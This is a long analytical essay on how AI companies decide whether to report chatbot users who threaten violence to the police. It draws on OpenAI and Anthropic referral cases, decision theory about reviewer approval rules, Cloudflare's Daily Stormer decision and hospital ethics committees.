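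Nobody seems to have measured *e*, and it could easily be lower than 30%. Poddar's psychologist contacted the police, but Tarasoff still died. Police who find no crime and no weapon may have no power to do more than talk to the user. Even when a report leads to an arrest, we can conclude little more than that it plausibly prevented harm. OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, describes a man whom OpenAI reported to the FBI over a plan to murder his ex-girlfriend. The entry credits the report with "plausibly" preventing harm.

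The formula also leaves out the risk that a police visit provokes an attack. If that risk is substantial, the company should subtract it from *e*. In an extreme case, a referral could do more harm than making no referral, even when the user is dangerous.

The formula does not include imminence. A user who will attack in eight months is as dangerous to the eventual victims as one who will attack tomorrow, and the police have longer to intervene. Imminence can still reasonably affect *p*, because people who are furious today often calm down, so a plan for tomorrow may be stronger evidence than a vague wish. But it should not be a separate requirement that can block a referral when the reviewer already thinks the user is likely to kill someone.

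### A hypothetical pool of 5,000 accounts

This example uses invented numbers. Suppose software flags 5,000 accounts, and 5 of them belong to people who will carry out an attack. A reviewer refers 80% of the dangerous users and 10% of the harmless ones to the police. The police receive 4 correct referrals and about 500 false alarms, and one dangerous user goes unreported. Only about 0.8% of the referrals are correct.

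This reviewer is fairly good at the job. A flagged account has a 0.1% chance of belonging to an attacker, and an account the reviewer refers has about eight times that chance. There are still many false alarms because 999 of every 1,000 flagged users are harmless, and even a small error rate produces hundreds of mistakes when applied to thousands of people.

If an attack is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, 0.8% is above the threshold of 0.33%, and the referrals do more good than harm. If it is 100 times as bad, the threshold is 3.2%, and the same referrals do more harm than good. Either way, the company can do better by looking at the cases separately. Suppose 50 of the referred users had named a target and said they had a weapon, and 3 of the 4 dangerous users were among them.

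| Referred accounts | Number | Dangerous users | Chance of an attack | Above 0.33%? | Above 3.2%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target and weapon | 50 | 3 | 6% | Yes | Yes |
| All others | 454 | 1 | 0.22% | No | No |
| Whole group | 504 | 4 | 0.8% | Yes | No |

The company should refer the 50 users and not the other 454, whichever threshold it has chosen. A manager who looked only at the average would either approve 454 referrals that do more harm than good or cancel 50 that are clearly justified. If an attack is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the 454 weaker referrals would prevent an expected loss of 300*H* but cause 453*H* of harm to innocent people.

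There is still an attacker among those 454 users. A company that follows the rule accepts that it will sometimes leave a killer unreported, and that the user's file may make that decision look terrible after the attack. It can make this happen less often by getting better at distinguishing dangerous users from harmless ones. If the reviewer still caught 80% of the dangerous users but referred only 2.4% of the harmless ones, about 3.2% of referrals would be correct. Adding reviewers might help, provided they don't all make the same mistakes.

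In practice, nobody will be able to tell whether a user's chance of attacking is 0.22% or 0.4%. But reviewers could sort cases into rough probability bands and check later how often users in each band turned out to be dangerous. The bands would also show when two reviewers who both call a threat "credible" have very different probabilities in mind.

### When to wait for more information

A reviewer who is unsure can also wait, which makes sense if the extra time is likely to change the decision and an attack is unlikely to come first. If a user has a 1% chance of attacking, and *L* is again 1,000*H* and *e* is 30%, an immediate referral prevents an expected loss of 3*H* and causes about 1*H* of expected harm to a harmless user, so the present evidence justifies it.

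Suppose another day of work would clear every harmless user without clearing any dangerous ones. Waiting would save about 1*H* but give up part of the 3*H* benefit, in proportion to the chance that a real attacker strikes that day. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if that chance is below about one in three. If the day's work would clear only a fifth of the harmless users, the chance has to be below about 7%.

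If an attack is equally likely to come on any day in the next eight months, the chance that it comes on a particular day is about 0.4%. A company can therefore usually take a day to read the user's older conversations or ask an expert before deciding, but not if the user has threatened to act that afternoon.

Waiting has no value if no new information will arrive. After a ban, keeping the case open for another month usually amounts to deciding not to refer it to the police. A company should set a deadline for any delay and state what it hopes to learn by then.

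### OpenAI's criteria and its referral numbers

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI staff reportedly met to discuss the criteria for police referrals and about 10 cases, with investigators and lawyers on opposing sides. The company was reportedly making 15 to 30 referrals a year.

Ten cases can show where colleagues disagree, but they are far too few to show how often users like these go on to attack anyone if the true rate is around one in a thousand. The investigators and lawyers may also have agreed about how dangerous the users were but disagreed about how bad a missed attack is compared with a needless police visit. More facts about the cases would not have resolved that kind of disagreement. Someone had to decide how many false alarms the company would accept to prevent one attack, and there is no public sign that anyone put a number on it.

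Rijo reports that OpenAI has since loosened its criteria, and that under the version published in April 2026, a user no longer has to specify a target, means and timing before the company can call the police. This is an improvement because requiring all three misses people who reveal only part of a plan, and a user who supplies them all is well past any threshold in the table above. But OpenAI kept the words "imminent and credible", so reviewers could still decide not to report a dangerous user whose plans seem distant.

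OpenAI made more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026. At that pace, it would make over 800 a year, roughly 27 to 53 times the reported earlier rate. More users and better detection may explain part of the rise, but an increase this large suggests OpenAI is now referring many people it would previously have only banned. It also seems to approach the police much more often than they approach it in an emergency, since it received 28 emergency requests for user data in the first half of the year.

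Rijo points out that OpenAI did not say how many of these referrals led to arrests or charges, which countries received them, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. The company's only evidence that referrals disrupt plots was two news stories, including the one about the Brazilian farmer. If only 0.8% of 200 referrals were correct, as in the invented pool, one or two would still have involved someone dangerous. The two stories are therefore compatible with either a very high or a very low rate of false alarms.

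A high rate would not prove that the new criteria are too loose, because referrals with a 1% chance of being right can be worth making if the possible attacks are severe enough. To judge the criteria, an outsider would need to know how many referrals were justified, what happened to the users who were wrongly referred, and how many people OpenAI decided not to report. The safety reports the company has promised to publish from 2027 may include some of this information.

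### Anthropic's referrals

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has also reported users to the police. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two cases from 2026 that received most of the attention. In one, a user told Claude on a Friday afternoon in August that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. The company notified the San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday and banned the account. The user told The San Francisco Standard, the local news site that broke the story, that he had been joking. He had not been arrested or charged when the site published its report on September 4.

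In the second case, in Florida, a woman told Claude at 5:10 a.m. on September 26 that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office. The next night she wrote that she had a new gun. According to *'You are never truly anonymous'* (Constantin, 2026), software flagged the messages and human reviewers reported them to the police. Deputies arrested her at home, and by September 30 she faced a felony charge for making a written threat. The sheriff said she later explained that she used AI like a "diary".

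In Florida, about four days passed between the first message and the charge. In San Francisco, Anthropic took more than three days to contact the police. A spokesperson told the Standard that the safeguards had worked "as intended", but a man who really had a rifle and a target would have had the whole weekend to attack. Reviewers may not have seen the message until Monday, or they may have seen it earlier and not believed it. If they didn't believe it, the referral needs a different justification.

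Anthropic has reported threats against its staff or offices to the San Francisco police at least nine times in 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026), which summarises police records that the Standard obtained. Five of the threats came from conversations with Claude or its customer support service. Anthropic gave the police identifying information in all five cases, even when its security staff doubted the threat.

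One of these users wrote on July 29 that they would take 20 pounds of C4 explosive to Anthropic's San Francisco office that afternoon. The company filed a police report the next day. Its analyst told the police that he did not find the threat credible because no attack had taken place. By then the report was too late to prevent the attack the user had described, and could help only if the user still intended to act or the police later had a use for the record.

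Anthropic also reported a man in Oklahoma who was angry about a refund and wrote in a support chat that he would come to the office with his pistol. The security employee checked his background, found a history of violent crime, and considered the threat credible, although Anthropic has no office in Oklahoma. The man said the company "did what it was supposed to do". He also said he could still use Claude, which is odd if Anthropic thought he might shoot its employees. A short delay, such as the one for this background check, can change a decision.

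In another case, Anthropic sent a user's messages and personal data to the FBI after he threatened its headquarters. South Korean police visited him and found no dangerous materials, according to Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police* (2026).

Any of these referrals might have been a false alarm, but none has been proved to be one. Somebody who was planning an attack would also claim to have been joking, and a search that finds no explosives shows only that the user had none at that address on that day. Even a conviction in Florida would not show that the woman was going to attack the sheriff's office, because the charge is for making the threat.

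Anthropic's privacy policy gives it wide discretion to share personal data with the police. Constantin reports that it can do so when it believes in good faith that this is "reasonably necessary" to prevent serious harm to a person or to property. The passage doesn't mention whether the harm must be imminent. Brinsa complains that Anthropic's policies establish what it may do, but not who decides, how quickly, or at what threshold.

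Most of the known cases also involved threats against Anthropic itself. Its employee in the AR-15 case told the police that he was not worried for his own safety but that the company wanted the incident on record. People are naturally more cautious about their colleagues' safety, and an office is an easy target to identify. Still, a false alarm does the same harm to a user who threatened Anthropic as to one who threatened a stranger. If the company would have ignored an equally doubtful threat against a school, it has set a lower threshold for its own staff than for everyone else. The public can't check this without knowing which threats Anthropic chose not to report.

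### Privacy and over-reporting

The privacy objection also covers users the police never visit. If users believe that a stranger may read their worst thoughts and pass them on, some will stop writing them down. A person with violent fantasies who wants help controlling them could lose a place to ask for it, and the company would lose its chance to notice the few who are dangerous. The formula above leaves out these harms because it includes only harm to the user under review.

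A company can allow for this by giving false alarms more weight, but it would be guessing how much more. The harm probably depends on how predictable the referrals are. Users can adapt to a narrow rule that they understand, such as one covering serious threats to kill real people. They have more reason to censor themselves if the rule is vague or if they read that someone was arrested over an entry in what she considered her diary.

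Police who receive too many weak referrals will also take every referral less seriously, including the strong ones. Suppose this reduces the chance of preventing an attack from 30% to 10%. If an attack is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold rises from 0.33% to about 1%, and many referrals that once seemed justified no longer are. Each company sees only its own cases, so it may keep sending more even as the police fall further behind.

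Child abuse reports go through NCMEC, whose staff can review them before the police have to act. The threats that OpenAI and Anthropic report have no equivalent clearinghouse. The companies could tell the police how strong they think the evidence is. A referral marked "we doubt this, but the user named a school" gives an officer a reason to make a quiet inquiry before sending an armed team.

A company may also not know where the user is. In the Futurism article on the reaction to OpenAI's referrals, Al-Sibai asked how the company works out users' precise locations for emergency responders. A billing address may be out of date or belong to a parent, and in the C4 case Anthropic had only a post office box to give the police. Officers who go to the wrong house won't stop the attack and will confront people who didn't write the messages.

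These are good reasons for a higher threshold, but they don't justify never calling the police. Even if an attack is only 100 times as bad as a false alarm and a report has just a 10% chance of preventing the attack, a company should report a user who has a 10% chance of killing someone.

Companies can also make false alarms less harmful by giving the police enough context to recognise them. In the AR-15 case, Anthropic told the police that the user was going to kill everyone at the company but did not provide chat transcripts, according to Common Dreams. OpenAI allegedly left out ChatGPT's replies in the Brazilian case. An officer who can read both sides of the conversation can more easily tell a joke or fiction from a plan. Sending the full exchange exposes more of the user's private life, but that is usually less harmful than a police raid based on part of a conversation.

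## Choosing who decides

Even with a good threshold, two careful people can read the same conversation and disagree about whether the user has crossed it, so the company has to settle beforehand whose answer is final. Six candidates could plausibly hold the right to decide on a police referral. The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Candidate | Knowledge of the case | Speed | Conflict of interest | Accountability |
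|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Best, having read the messages | Minutes | Small, apart from fear of blame for a miss | Weak: a junior employee whom outsiders can't identify |
| Head of investigations | Good, with many other cases to compare | Minutes to hours, if someone is always on call | Moderate: may want to protect the team's record | Strong inside the company |
| Legal department | Depends on what investigators pass on | Hours | Large: the company is the client | Moderate: legal advice is usually confidential |
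| Senior executive | Usually a summary | Hours to days | Large: also responsible for revenue and reputation | Strong, if the company names the executive |
| Standing committee | Good, if members read the file | Days, unless a small group is on call | Depends on the members | Weak, because members share the blame |
| Outside body | Poor until the company sends the file | Days or longer | Small | Potentially the strongest, if it publishes its reasons |

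A reviewer can call the police before anyone else has opened the file. But each reviewer sees only some of the cases, so two of them can apply very different thresholds for months without noticing. The head of investigations sees the whole team's work and can correct such differences. The head will sometimes be asleep or on holiday, so the company needs a deputy with the same powers.

Lawyers have to advise on whether a disclosure is legal, but how likely a user is to shoot someone is not a legal question. They also owe loyalty to the company, whose interests may differ from those of the user or the possible victim.

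A senior executive usually depends on a summary, so whoever writes it strongly influences the decision. Executives also have reasons to care about bad publicity. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs allege that concern about publicity affected OpenAI's decision, which OpenAI denies. Even an executive who ignored publicity would find that hard to prove afterwards.

OpenAI's investigators and lawyers both report to Jason Kwon, an executive there, so he is the obvious person to settle a dispute between them, though he has not said that he does. He told Bond that people on these teams know they "may have to make a decision" that they will think about for the rest of their lives. This suggests the teams decide some cases themselves, but he might have said the same of people who only make recommendations.

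A standing committee, like those many hospitals use for ethical disputes, brings in more kinds of expertise but is hard to assemble at night. *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2026) reports that OpenAI has an eight-person expert committee that advises on users' mental well-being, but advising on policy is a different job from ruling on one user's messages within an hour.

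An outside body would have the least reason to protect the company, but it can't read private chats until the company sends them, and sending them exposes the user to strangers before any decision is made. Such a body would probably be more useful for checking a sample of past decisions than for making urgent ones.

For most referrals, the head of investigations seems the best choice, because that person knows the case and is senior enough to answer for the result. The company should also publish which job carries this power. Aaronson and Moreno searched the websites of OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek in December 2025 and found that none identified who among its staff, managers or board was accountable for responsible AI. The companies may have had clear internal rules, but a user or a victim's family could not have found out whom to hold responsible.

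*AI Accomplices?*, a later paper by Aaronson and Moreno, examines what Anthropic, Baidu and Meta publish about their approach to violent content. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, published it on November 23, 2026. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* describes the paper as a search for the chain of decisions between a flagged message and a call to the police.

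### Separating proposals from approvals

The head of investigations can make the final decision without handling the whole case alone. In *Separation of Ownership and Control* (1983), the economists Fama and Jensen asked how organisations survive when the people making decisions don't bear most of the financial consequences, as when managers of a large company mostly risk the stockholders' money.

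Fama and Jensen divide a decision into four steps. In a police referral, they would look like this:

- **Initiation:** an investigator proposes a referral.
- **Ratification:** the head of investigations approves or rejects it.
- **Implementation:** the investigator sends the file to the police.
- **Monitoring:** someone checks how the case turned out and how well the staff performed.

"Separation of Ownership and Control" calls initiating and implementing a decision "decision management", and ratifying and monitoring it "decision control". It argues that where decision-makers don't bear the consequences, no individual should have exclusive rights to both management and control of the same decision. Under this rule, an investigator could still propose one referral and approve a colleague's. Auditors similarly recommend that an employee who bills customers should not also record their payments.

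Senior executives need not make every decision. Fama and Jensen emphasise "specific information", meaning detailed knowledge that is difficult to pass on. An investigator who has read several evenings of messages may have noticed a change in tone that is hard to summarise. Investigators should therefore propose referrals, and the person approving them should be close enough to the work to read the messages too.

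Fama and Jensen accept that the same few people may both manage and control decisions in a small firm, provided those people own the firm and bear the losses. A start-up with two safety employees can't rely on this exception, because other people suffer if the employees make a mistake. The two employees can still check each other's proposals.

Fama and Jensen's theory is limited here because it explains how organisations protect the people whose money is at risk. A board that protected its stockholders perfectly might still prefer the referrals that caused the least embarrassment. Competition may eliminate companies that waste investors' money without eliminating those that report the wrong users. Separating the steps makes it harder for one person to act on a whim or hide a mistake, but the company still has to tell the person who approves referrals to consider users and victims.

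### Cloudflare and the Daily Stormer

In August 2017, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, made a decision of this kind almost alone. Cloudflare protects websites from attacks that flood them with traffic until they go offline, and its customers included the Daily Stormer, a neo-Nazi site. Gizmodo's *Cloudflare is No Longer Protecting Neo-Nazi Site The Daily Stormer* reports that employees debated the site's future, with some arguing that Cloudflare should keep protecting sites regardless of their content. Prince cut the site off the next day.

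In an email to staff obtained by Gizmodo, Prince called this "an arbitrary decision" that differed from what he had discussed with his senior team the day before. He wrote that he had woken up in a bad mood, called the legal team to tell them what would happen, and had the trust and safety team stop the service. "No one should have that power," he added.

Prince emphasized a different reason in public, writing in *Why We Terminated Daily Stormer* that the tipping point was a claim by the site's operators that Cloudflare secretly supported their ideology. Both explanations may be true, but only the email showed that he had departed from the previous day's discussion.

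In the public post, Prince argued that people should be able to know the rules of a system they use, and that decisions under those rules should be public and not arbitrary. He thought courts, legislators and the police, rather than companies, had the legitimacy to restrict content. He also worried that Cloudflare would now find it harder to resist a government that wanted another site removed.

Prince acted quickly, and everyone knew who was responsible. He may also have been right about the Daily Stormer. But he proposed, approved and ordered the removal himself, and the lawyers heard about it only after he had decided. His candour afterwards let people criticise the decision, but nobody had been in a position to stop it.

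In 2022 Cloudflare was under pressure to drop Kiwi Farms, a forum whose targets included women and LGBTQ people. Prince and a colleague wrote that Cloudflare should not hold the power to terminate security services, according to Techdirt's *An (Im)perfect Way Forward On Infrastructure Moderation?* He reversed course over a weekend and blocked the forum, though he called the decision "extraordinary" and "dangerous". Fortune (2022) counted it as the third such site that Cloudflare had dropped, after the Daily Stormer and the message board 8chan.

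Cloudflare could have restored any of these sites the next morning, but a chief executive who was in a bad mood and referred a user to the police could not undo the referral as easily.

### One approval or two

A company that wants a second opinion has to decide what happens when the two opinions differ. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) compares two ways of organising people who accept or reject projects and sometimes make mistakes. In a "polyarchy", a project goes ahead if either of two people accepts it. In a "hierarchy", the first person passes accepted projects to the second, who must also accept them.

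If two people each independently accept a project with probability *q*, it goes ahead with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)² when one approval is enough (a polyarchy) and *q*² when both must approve. A polyarchy therefore rejects fewer good projects but accepts more bad ones, while each person's ability to judge projects stays the same.

The reviewer in the earlier example refers 80% of dangerous users and 10% of harmless ones. With a second, equally good reviewer, the pair refers 96% of dangerous users and 19% of harmless ones if either may make a referral, or 64% and 1% if both must agree.

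The next table applies these rates to the same 5,000 flagged accounts, of which 5 belong to future attackers. *H* (the harm of a false alarm), *L* (the loss from an attack) and the 30% chance of preventing an attack are unchanged. The net benefit is the expected loss prevented minus the harm to harmless users. The last row adds a third reviewer, who is equally good and reads only the cases where the first two disagree.

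| Who must approve | Dangerous users referred | Harmless users referred | Correct referrals | Net benefit if *L* = 100*H* | If *L* = 1,000*H* | If *L* = 5,000*H* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single reviewer | 4 | 500 | 0.8% | −380*H* | 700*H* | 5,500*H* |
| Either of two | 4.8 | 949 | 0.5% | −805*H* | 490*H* | 6,250*H* |
| Both of two | 3.2 | 50 | 6.0% | 46*H* | 910*H* | 4,750*H* |
| Two of three | 4.5 | 140 | 3.1% | −5*H* | 1,200*H* | 6,580*H* |

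Requiring both reviewers to agree does more good than letting either one act alone, unless an attack is at least about 1,900 times as bad as a false alarm. Requiring agreement misses nearly two of the five attackers, but it also reduces police referrals from 954 to about 53, so the police have more time to investigate each one.

Sah and Stiglitz's analysis helps explain why. The two rules give different results only when the reviewers disagree, so the company can choose between them by asking whether those cases are worth referring. In this example, the reviewers disagree about 1.6 dangerous users and 899 harmless ones. About 0.18% of these users are dangerous, which is below the 0.33% needed to justify referral if an attack is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm.

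The answer depends on attackers being rare. Sah and Stiglitz show that when good and bad projects are equally common and the stakes are equal, one approval should be enough if a reviewer is more likely to reject a good project than accept a bad one. This reviewer misses 20% of dangerous users and wrongly refers 10% of harmless ones, so one approval should be enough under those conditions.

A third reviewer catches many of the dangerous users whom one of the first two missed. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) describes the general trade-off, in which a group may avoid some of a single decision-maker's worst errors but uses more working hours.

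The rules require very different amounts of reviewer time. If both reviewers must agree, the second reads only what the first wants to refer, and the team makes about 5,500 readings. If either may act, the second reads everything the first dismissed, and the total is about 9,500. The two-of-three rule takes about 10,900. A company with few reviewers might do more good by using the extra hours to read accounts nobody has opened.

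### When reviewers make the same mistakes

These figures assume that the reviewers' mistakes are independent. Suppose the second reviewer sees the first one's verdict and copies it half the time. When both must agree, they then refer 72% of dangerous users and 5.5% of harmless ones, and the number of false alarms rises from 50 to about 275. If the second reviewer always copies the first, the results are the same as with one reviewer.

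A shared bias can be worse because reviewers can all make the same mistake without copying each other. If the training manual teaches reviewers to treat violent stories as harmless, and one of the five attackers writes about the plan as a story, every reviewer will dismiss that account. Even if any one of a hundred reviewers could make a referral, the team would catch at most four of the five.

Reviewers still need to share facts. If one learns that the user has bought a rifle, the other should know. But the second reviewer should write down a judgement before seeing the first one's, and should preferably come from another team or have different training.

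The approval rule may also change how people judge. In Sah and Stiglitz's model, people who can accept a project alone set a higher standard than people whose approval someone else will check. A reviewer who knows a colleague must also agree may therefore approve weaker referrals, and the 80% and 10% rates would no longer hold. A company that changes its approval rule should measure both rates again.

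### The unilateralist's curse

The risk of a harmful intervention grows with the number of people who can act alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine several people who all want to do good and can each take the same action without the others' consent. Each person estimates the action's value with some random error and acts if the estimate is positive. A harmful action therefore happens if even one person overestimates its value enough to think it is beneficial.

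This can happen even when nobody is selfish or biased. In one of their examples, the true value of an action is −1, and the errors in people's estimates follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A single person would wrongly act about 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one acts is about 50%.

The paper illustrates this with Thomas Austin, who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same. Austin thought a few rabbits "could do little harm", but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

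About a dozen OpenAI employees reportedly discussed the Tumbler Ridge account. Suppose 12 people with the error rates in the example all read each user's file, and any one of them could refer the user. If they judged independently, they would refer 72% of harmless users and almost all dangerous ones. The rule would suit a company that cared only about not missing dangerous users.

The curse also applies when any one person can block an action. Bostrom and colleagues compare the power to act alone with this kind of power, such as the veto each permanent member of the United Nations Security Council has over resolutions. If any of the same 12 people could block a referral, the company would refer only about 7% of dangerous users. Adding people with a veto can prevent almost all warnings, even though it can look cautious.

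The number of people who can act on the same file is what matters. A company with 200 reviewers has no special problem if only one of them reads each case, although it is still exposed to any error that reviewer makes.

The curse is a good argument against individual referral powers when several people have read the file, the evidence is weak and there is time to consult others, but a poor one when a user has named a school and said the attack is this afternoon. If that user has a 10% chance of carrying it out and an attack is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, a referral prevents an expected loss of 30*H* and causes 0.9*H* of expected harm to a harmless user. The reviewer should make the referral even if the 10% estimate could be badly wrong. When an action is beneficial, letting more people take it makes it more likely to happen.

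A colleague's objection is evidence, even in an emergency. If the colleague recognises the threat as a song lyric, the 10% estimate should fall sharply.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people share what they know, or require a higher estimated value before acting because others could also act. People can also follow a group decision while keeping their own opinions, which the paper sums up as "comply in action, defy in thought". A majority vote works well in their model. Letting only the tallest person decide also works well, because the most optimistic person no longer decides by default.

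Height is a silly qualification, as the authors recognise, but the example shows that much of the benefit comes from letting one identified person decide. A company can do better by choosing someone who knows how to judge threats.

*Unilateralist* has become a criticism in some circles. The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that fear of punishment, group loyalty and conformity already strongly discourage people from acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues accept that mavericks and whistleblowers may have done more good than harm overall, and discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War.

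The objection has some merit inside a company, where a junior reviewer may keep quiet rather than contradict a manager. It is a good reason to make dissent easy, but a weaker one for letting every reviewer call the police, because a reviewer who is routinely allowed to call them isn't defying anyone by doing so.

### Power to stop and power to proceed

Sah and Stiglitz also discuss rules under which a project goes ahead unless people veto it. If everyone answers, requiring both reviewers to approve a referral is the same as letting either one veto it. But if the second reviewer is asleep and the first doesn't object, the referral goes ahead under the veto rule and not under the approval rule. If a company doesn't choose a default for missing answers, the wording of its procedure will set one.

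The company should give more people power over whichever step is easier to reverse. If a threat has no date, holding a referral to the police until tomorrow usually does little harm, while sending it could bring armed officers to the wrong house. So several people can reasonably have the power to hold a referral, even though only one can send it. If the user threatens to attack today, waiting is the irreversible step, so a hold must expire quickly.

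Any reviewer should be able to ban a user who seems dangerous, because the company can restore the account later. Restoring it should require someone else's approval, because a mistake would give an attacker access to the tool again.

Some groups, such as the legal department, should be able to stop a referral but not order one. A lawyer can block a disclosure that would break the law, but should have to name the law. Otherwise, a lawyer who thinks the threat is weak could use the veto to overrule the investigators, who understand that question better.

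### A sample allocation of decision rights

The table below is for a company with investigators on duty day and night. A case is "urgent" if an attack could happen before the ordinary process is finished. The deadlines are counted from when someone escalates the case. They are suggestions, and a company should adjust them once it knows how long its staff need.

In an ordinary case, two investigators read the file separately, and then the head of investigations decides. If the two disagree, the head acts as the third reader. In an urgent case, one investigator can act alone. If nobody answers, the reviewer who escalated the case can call the police, because otherwise the company would do nothing.

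Suppose the user who asked when a former manager leaves the office adds, "I'll be waiting for him tonight." The reviewer bans the account and calls the investigator on duty. If neither that investigator nor the deputy answers within 15 minutes, the reviewer calls the police. If the user had never mentioned a time, two investigators would have until the next day to read the older messages and look for signs of a plan.

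Threats against the company's staff need a separate row because the people threatened may work alongside those deciding. Such threats can be serious. According to *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, last summer guards in Anthropic's lobby stopped a man who said that an executive would be killed. The security team should protect the building at once, but someone outside that team should decide whether to refer the user, using the same threshold as for a threat against a stranger.

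Communications and public policy staff are not in the table because they have no knowledge that would help judge the threat, though they may need to know about a referral afterwards.

| Decision | Decider | Deputy | Deadline | Default if nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban a user who appears to be planning violence | Reviewer | Another reviewer on the same shift | 1 hour | Software suspends the account until someone reads the file |
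| Restore a banned account | Investigator who did not approve the ban | Another investigator new to the case | 7 days | The ban stays, and the appeal goes to the head of investigations |
| Make an urgent referral | Investigator on duty | Second investigator on duty | 15 minutes | The reviewer who escalated the case calls the police |
| Make an ordinary referral | Head of investigations, after two separate readings | Deputy head of investigations | 24 hours | The referral goes ahead if both readers supported it; if they disagreed, a third investigator decides |
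| Block a referral on legal grounds | Lawyer on call | Second lawyer on call | 15 minutes if urgent, otherwise within the 24 hours | The referral goes ahead |
| Refer a user who threatened company staff | Head of investigations, never the security team | Deputy head of investigations | The same as for any other threat | The same as for any other threat |
| Correct a mistaken referral | Head of investigations | Deputy head of investigations | 1 hour | The investigator who found the mistake tells the police |

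## Whether a committee should advise or bind

The allocation above gives each final decision to one person. A company could instead give the hard cases to a committee, but it would then have to choose how much power the committee has. The person in charge can reject an advisory committee's recommendation, whereas others in the organisation must follow a binding committee's decision. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which recommends safeguards for its models, is advisory.

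Hospitals have tried both advisory and binding committees. Their ethics committees help with decisions such as whether to take a dying patient off a ventilator, where a mistake can be permanent and people often disagree about values as well as facts. Most only advise, but in Texas a committee's decision can lead a hospital to withdraw life support against the family's wishes. Many pandemic plans also gave binding power to triage teams.

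### How an ethics consultation works

Suppose a patient is unconscious, her daughter wants every possible treatment, and a nurse thinks the treatment is only prolonging the patient's pain. Either of them can usually call the hospital's ethics service. In *Ethics Consultation in U.S. Hospitals*, Fox, Danis and colleagues (2021) surveyed a sample of 600 hospitals, and every active service in their results let anyone involved in a case request a consultation. Staff use this right far more than families do. According to another part of the same survey, patients and families never make a request at 56% of hospitals.

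At about two-thirds of hospitals, a small team usually handles the case. The others rely mainly on the full committee or a single consultant. The team reads the patient's record, talks to the staff and usually the family, and may bring everyone together. On average, services recommend a single best course of action in 46% of cases and describe a range of acceptable ones in 50%.

Doctors and nurses make up nearly half of the people who do hospital ethics consultations. Social workers, chaplains and administrators are the next largest groups, and only 2% are professional ethicists. The consultation service at the University of California, Irvine, also includes legal and risk management staff, according to *Characterization of patients requiring inpatient hospital ethics consults*. It usually meets the treating doctors within 24 hours of a request and can take urgent cases at night or on weekends.

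### Why most committees only advise

One of the earliest and most famous of these committees had binding power. In the early 1960s, a kidney centre in Seattle could keep people with kidney failure alive through long-term dialysis, but it had only a few machines. Doctors first ruled out medically unsuitable patients. A committee of seven, most of them without medical training, then chose among the rest, and most of the people they turned down could expect to die. The members worked anonymously and considered matters such as income, marriage and church attendance.

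After Life magazine described the committee in 1962, critics accused it of saving people who resembled its own members. David Sanders and Jesse Dukeminier wrote in 1968 that the Pacific Northwest was no place for a Henry David Thoreau with bad kidneys. In 1972 Congress extended Medicare to nearly everyone with kidney failure, which removed most of the need to choose between patients.

The modern hospital ethics committee owes much to the case of Karen Ann Quinlan, who was unconscious and on a ventilator that her father wanted the doctors to remove. In 1976 the Supreme Court of New Jersey ruled that they could do so without legal liability if her guardian and family agreed, her doctors saw no reasonable possibility that she would regain consciousness, and a hospital ethics committee confirmed that prognosis. The committee's job was to check a medical prediction. The doctors removed the ventilator,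 but Quinlan could breathe without it, and she lived until 1985.

According to Hoffman and Tarzian, New Jersey's health department then required hospitals to have an ethics or prognosis committee, and Maryland passed its own law in 1987. They suggest the greatest push came in 1992, when the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, began requiring a way to resolve ethical dilemmas in patient care. A hospital could meet that requirement without giving a committee any power over doctors.

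The American Medical Association (2022) tells doctors who give ethics consultations to act as "advisors and educators rather than decision makers", and says nobody should have to accept their recommendations. The law supports this arrangement, since a patient, or whoever speaks for the patient, has the right to refuse treatment, and the treating doctor is legally responsible for the care. A committee that could overrule them would have power over a patient it might never have examined. Many consultants also doubt that they know better than anyone else what is right. *Who am I to Say?* argues against this modesty and for training consultants to give firmer moral advice.

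The same hospitals accept a binding committee for medical research. An institutional review board must approve most studies on people before they begin, and hospital managers cannot authorise a study the board has rejected. *From the Editor* (2016) traces these boards to research abuses such as the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated. A researcher has a personal interest in going ahead, and most studies can wait a few weeks for an answer. A doctor treating a patient in intensive care usually has no such interest, and the decision usually cannot wait that long.

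### A trial of ethics consultations

Schneiderman and colleagues ran the best-known test of whether the advice helps, published in the medical journal JAMA in 2003. They studied 551 intensive care patients at seven American hospitals. Each patient's treatment had led to a conflict over values, such as a family wanting more treatment than the doctors did. They randomly assigned 278 patients to be offered an ethics consultation and the other 273 to receive usual care.

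Among patients who died before leaving hospital, those in the consultation group spent about three fewer days there, 1.4 fewer in intensive care and 1.7 fewer on a ventilator. The researchers interviewed doctors, nurses, patients and relatives about the consultations, and 87% said the consultations had helped.

The researchers found no significant difference in deaths, which reassured people who feared that consultations were a way of ending treatment early, but the trial was too small to settle whether consultations affect the death rate. The figures in *Clinical ethics consultations* and *The effect of shared decision-making for critically ill patients* imply that 173 of 276 patients (63%) died in the consultation group and 156 of 270 (58%) in the other. Chance could easily produce that gap. The results are compatible with anything from a death rate about 3 percentage points lower with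 consultations to one about 13 points higher.

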